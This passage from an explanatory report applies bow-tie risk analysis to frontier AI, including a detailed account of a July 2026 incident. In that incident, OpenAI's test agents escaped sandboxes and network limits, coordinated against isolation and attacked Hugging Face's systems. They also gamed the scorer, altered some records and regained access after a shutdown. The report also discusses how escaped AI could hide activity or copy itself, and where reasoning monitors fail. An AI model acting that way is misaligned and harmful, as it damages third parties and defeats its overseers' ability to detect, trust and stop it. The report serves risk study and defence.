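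Even without good data on dependence, a company can calculate the risk twice, first assuming that its barriers fail independently and then assuming that they fail together. If both totals fall on the same side of the acceptable limit, the company does not need to know which assumption is closer to the truth. With a limit of 20%, the risk in the June 2026 model is acceptable if the barriers are independent but not if they are fully dependent, so the company would have to test how its barriers fail together before relying on the calculation.

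## What can still be stopped after the top event

When preventive barriers fail together, the outcome depends on the mitigative barriers on the right side of the diagram. These only have to reduce the harm, but somebody has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm is complete. That person often works for a different organisation from the one that lost control, and may not know that anything has happened.

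### Barriers against misuse outside the AI company

Once someone who intends mass harm has gotten usable help from a model, the AI company can cut off further help, but it cannot take back what the person has learned. People outside the company control most of the remaining barriers.

On the path to an epidemic, the strongest of these barriers is probably a DNA supplier that screens its orders. The supplier can refuse a dangerous order before the person has anything to release, and auditors can check the screening with test orders. Its weakness is that some suppliers may not screen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. The barrier then fails for 14.5% of people who choose a supplier at random, and for everyone who knows which suppliers do not screen. Perfect screening software would only lower the 14.5%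 to 10%. A rule that made every supplier screen would lower the failure rate to 5% for both groups.

The police need a lead, which the AI company's monitoring can supply unless the person is using a stolen model. They also need time to investigate. Building a biological weapon may take months, which gives the police a chance, but a cyberattack can be over before an officer has read the first report.

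Public health services act last, after the release, and their response can be partly successful. If an outbreak doubles every four days, a response that starts 20 days late faces 32 times as many cases. An event tree with one branch for success and one for failure can't show this difference, so separate branches for early and late detection would be better.

The target of a cyberattack runs its own defences. The attack is a consequence on the AI company's diagram and a threat on the target's, so the target's preventive barriers serve as mitigative barriers for the AI company. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to rely on such defences in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models helped to flag the intrusion, and analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000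 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands, so it had to use an openly available model on its own computers. A filter that is a preventive barrier against misuse can therefore also be a degradation factor for another organisation's emergency response.

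Insurance does not belong on any of these lines because it transfers the cost of harm to someone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* counts a measure as mitigation only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

### Whether anything works once an AI has escaped control

A pessimist about loss of control would leave the right side of that diagram empty, because an AI that has got past its permissions, monitors and containment has already shown that it can defeat such controls. The emergency response relies on similar controls, since people have to notice the AI and then cut off its access. An AI with goals of its own would also have a reason to prevent this, for example by hiding its activity or copying itself to computers outside its operators' control. The severity score in the June 2026 preprint instead assumes that mitigation usually works.

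Part of the pessimist's argument is about selection, because the agents that escape are not typical agents. In this invented example, 5% of agents are strong and 95% are weak:

| Step | Chance for a weak agent | Chance for a strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds its permissions | 30% | 100% |
| Then escapes containment | 3.3% | 90% |
| Then defeats the emergency response | 2% | 90% |

The emergency response would fail 6.4% of the time if every agent faced it. But 83% of the agents that escape are strong, so the response fails after 75% of escapes. A company that rehearsed only with weak agents would measure a failure rate of 2%.

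If the team moves the top event from the escape to the moment when an agent exceeds its permissions, containment moves to the right side of the diagram and becomes a mitigative barrier. The top event then happens with 33.5% of agents instead of 5.4%, and the barriers after it fail 12% of the time instead of 75%. The chance of a catastrophe is 4.1% in both diagrams because the barriers are the same. The earlier top event gives the team a reason to plan for minor breaches, which are common enough to study and leave time to act.

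The pessimist is still partly right. Strong agents cause more than 99% of the catastrophes in this example, so stopping many weak agents would hardly change the total. Minor breaches help only if the operators use them to identify strong agents and withdraw those agents before they escape.

If nothing can be done after an escape, the barriers on the left side of the bow tie have to prevent it. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimates of risk with firm guarantees against the worst events. They want AI developers to do the same, but say that today's systems are too opaque to support strong guarantees. They therefore recommend research into AI that developers can prove is safe.

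People who are more hopeful about recovery reply that early losses of control will be limited. The first systems to escape, they argue, will be less capable than later ones and will make mistakes, so operators can shut them down and repair the weaknesses. The Hugging Face incident is a real case for checking this argument.

### The Hugging Face incident as a bow tie

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in *sandboxes*, closed environments meant to keep them away from other systems, and left some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

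In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

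OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, and Hugging Face later published its own timeline. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events inside OpenAI from a conference talk. The accounts differ on the agents' goal. Hugging Face infers that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

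| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Testing resumes with a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
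| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | A third alert, about OpenAI's own systems, leads staff to start stopping the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents carried out the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

A bow tie drawn after the fact could look like this:

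| Part | In the incident |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards |
| Threat | Agents that cannot solve a task look for another way to pass |
| Preventive barriers that failed | The sandbox; limits on network access; access controls on a shared internal service; staff response to the June and July 5 alerts |
| Top event | Agents reach the public internet from a closed test on July 8 |
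| Mitigative barriers that failed or came late | OpenAI's monitoring and its means of stopping the test; Hugging Face's internal access controls; Hugging Face's detection and response |
| Consequences | Agents run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, take credentials and download four private code repositories |

Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, which appeared to be connected to the tests. The agents also broke into a customer's environment at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

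Two things seem to have ended the attack, and neither was a response by OpenAI. Early on July 12, many of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, including those of every central coordinator Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers do not know why. Hugging Face then cut off the agents' access on July 13, six days before OpenAI's third alert. Cutting off access was a mitigative barrier that worked, although late. The end of the runs counts as a barrier only if somebody stopped them on purpose.

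This partly supports the hopeful view, since people regained control and the known damage was small compared with a catastrophe. But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive or gain power, so the incident is weak evidence about an AI that resists being shut down. The danger also continued after July 13. On July 19, agents running on a different model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain control of an internal OpenAI service.

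The two reports also differ on whether people can trust the records they need for a response. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in about 7% of the agent records they examined. The changes were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published, so they could not address the difference. If agents can alter such records on a larger scale, people may miss real events and respond to false ones.

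One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a similar concern among researchers, who say that better security alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. One incident cannot confirm these judgements about future systems, but they identify the weakness in the hopeful reply. Recovering from a limited system helps only if people correct the problem before a more capable system has it.

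### Where the top event could have been

Control had already failed in May by the general definition used earlier, which is that an agent acts outside the limits its operators have set. Dating the top event to July 8 simplifies the diagram, but it also hides most of the time available to OpenAI.

If the top event is the unauthorised internet access on May 26, there were 46 days left before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If it is the takeover of the internal service on June 26, there were 15 days left. The July 8 top event leaves just over three days. If the top event were the break-in itself, everything OpenAI could have done would be on the left of the diagram, and the right would contain only Hugging Face's response.

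The May events occurred in different runs, and OpenAI has found no evidence that its agents' activity on Hugging Face's site on May 26 was connected to the July attack. The May events are still relevant because the research prototype was in training while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. An early top event would have given staff a reason to ask what the model was learning, as well as how to close the network gap.

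### Detection and response time

Monitoring belongs on the right side only if the whole response is faster than the harm. Suppose that after the top event, harm is equally likely to begin in any hour, and takes an average time *m* to arrive. If the response takes a time *t*, then:

P(response comes too late) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

The July agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems. The middle column uses three days as the average, though one incident is not enough to estimate an average. The last column assumes agents that need only three hours.

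| Time needed to detect and stop the agents | Too late, if harm takes three days on average | Too late, if harm takes three hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4% | 28% |
| 1 day | 28% | Almost 100% |
| 11.5 days | 98% | Almost 100% |

OpenAI's third alert came about 11.5 days after the agents reached the internet on July 8, so OpenAI's response was too late to help Hugging Face. The table also shows why a given response time has no stable failure rate. A company that always responds within an hour becomes 20 times as likely to be too late if the agents become 24 times as fast.

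The response on July 19 was much quicker, and the first steps to stop the test came about five and a half hours after the alert. But by then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and had taken full control of a server. The agents also moved quickly at Hugging Face, going from running a command on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. That attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

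OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the rule is to pause the work. OpenAI claims that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. The monitor also depends on models continuing to reveal their plans in writing, and GPT-6 Astra does this less reliably than earlier models.

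The rule about pausing may be more valuable than the faster alert. On June 27, the alert worked and staff traced it to the right test, but they decided the test could continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it, two weeks before the break-in. The rule will be hard to keep if most alerts are false. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 10,000, a million runs produce 100 false alerts, each of which could interrupt someone's research. Staff who have seen dozens of false alerts may be quick to dismiss the next one, so alert fatigue is a degradation factor for this barrier.

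The response was slower at Australia's Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June, was discovered in August and was reported to the government in September. Discovery therefore took one to three months, and the government was told two to four months after the access. A response this slow is no barrier to harm that occurs within days, but it can still limit continuing harm, such as the later use of exposed records or credentials.

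The comparison also shows that notifying the affected organisation is a separate step from discovering the intrusion. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and could cut off access without waiting for OpenAI. An organisation that has not noticed an intrusion depends on whoever discovers it, and cannot revoke credentials or warn people until it is told. A bow tie should therefore list notification as its own step in the response, with a named person and a time limit.

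Attribution can also limit harm by keeping governments from blaming the wrong country. For five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the public did not know whose agents were responsible. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A government that blamed the wrong country during those five days could have made such a crisis much worse. OpenAI learned of its role partly by luck, when it asked Hugging Face to replace some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

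### What a diagram drawn beforehand would have shown

A team at OpenAI could have drawn a useful bow tie in the spring of 2026, with one line for customer use and another for internal tests. The customer line would have had several barriers that the test line lacked, such as filters on hacking requests and a second model that reviews risky actions. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software cut the rate at which agents compromised outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate in the test set-up. The team would have had a good reason to leave out some of these protections, which would have interfered with the tests. But the test line would have shown how much depended on the sandbox and the network limits.

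Drawing the right side of the bow tie would have raised the question of who stops the test if an agent gets out, and how quickly. OpenAI's plans since the incident include clearer authority to pause work and tools that can halt a whole type of test at once. A team that had tried to draw these barriers beforehand could have found that they were missing.

The diagram would probably not have shown 1,200 agents working together. Since OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, a team would naturally have drawn only one, and would have counted the sandbox and the network limits as separate barriers. The team could not have listed software weaknesses that nobody had discovered. The diagram also would not have shown that training was rewarding agents for exploring outside their tasks, because that is a feedback loop and a bow tie shows only one-way paths from causes to consequences. STPA would have been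 more likely to reveal this last problem, since it involves examining the feedback each controller receives.

After May, the team would no longer have needed to imagine most of this, because an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. But OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 the message board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. A bow tie would have helped only if somebody had updated it with what the internal team had seen and shown it to those leaders.

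### Preparing for the next incident

A plan is a barrier only if people can carry it out, and for an emergency stop they need an up-to-date list of every running copy. In the July shutdown, OpenAI began stopping the test on July 19 and blocked it completely by July 20. By July 23, it reported that it had shut down all work with the research prototype's family of models, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version. A company could audit its emergency stop with a drill, by planting a harmless alert and measuring how long it takes for the last copy to stop.

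Hugging Face advises organisations that may be attacked to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves, so that another company's filters do not block their investigation. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen credentials and other sensitive evidence on their own computers.

Investigations can improve barriers, though they are not barriers themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks outside researchers need, including the ability to run the models involved, complete records and interviews with staff. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 agent records, but could not run the research prototype. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded assessing how well its safeguards and planned repairs work. The evidence about OpenAI's side of the response therefore comes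 mainly from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. To judge whether the new barriers work, outsiders would need to test them and time the response themselves.
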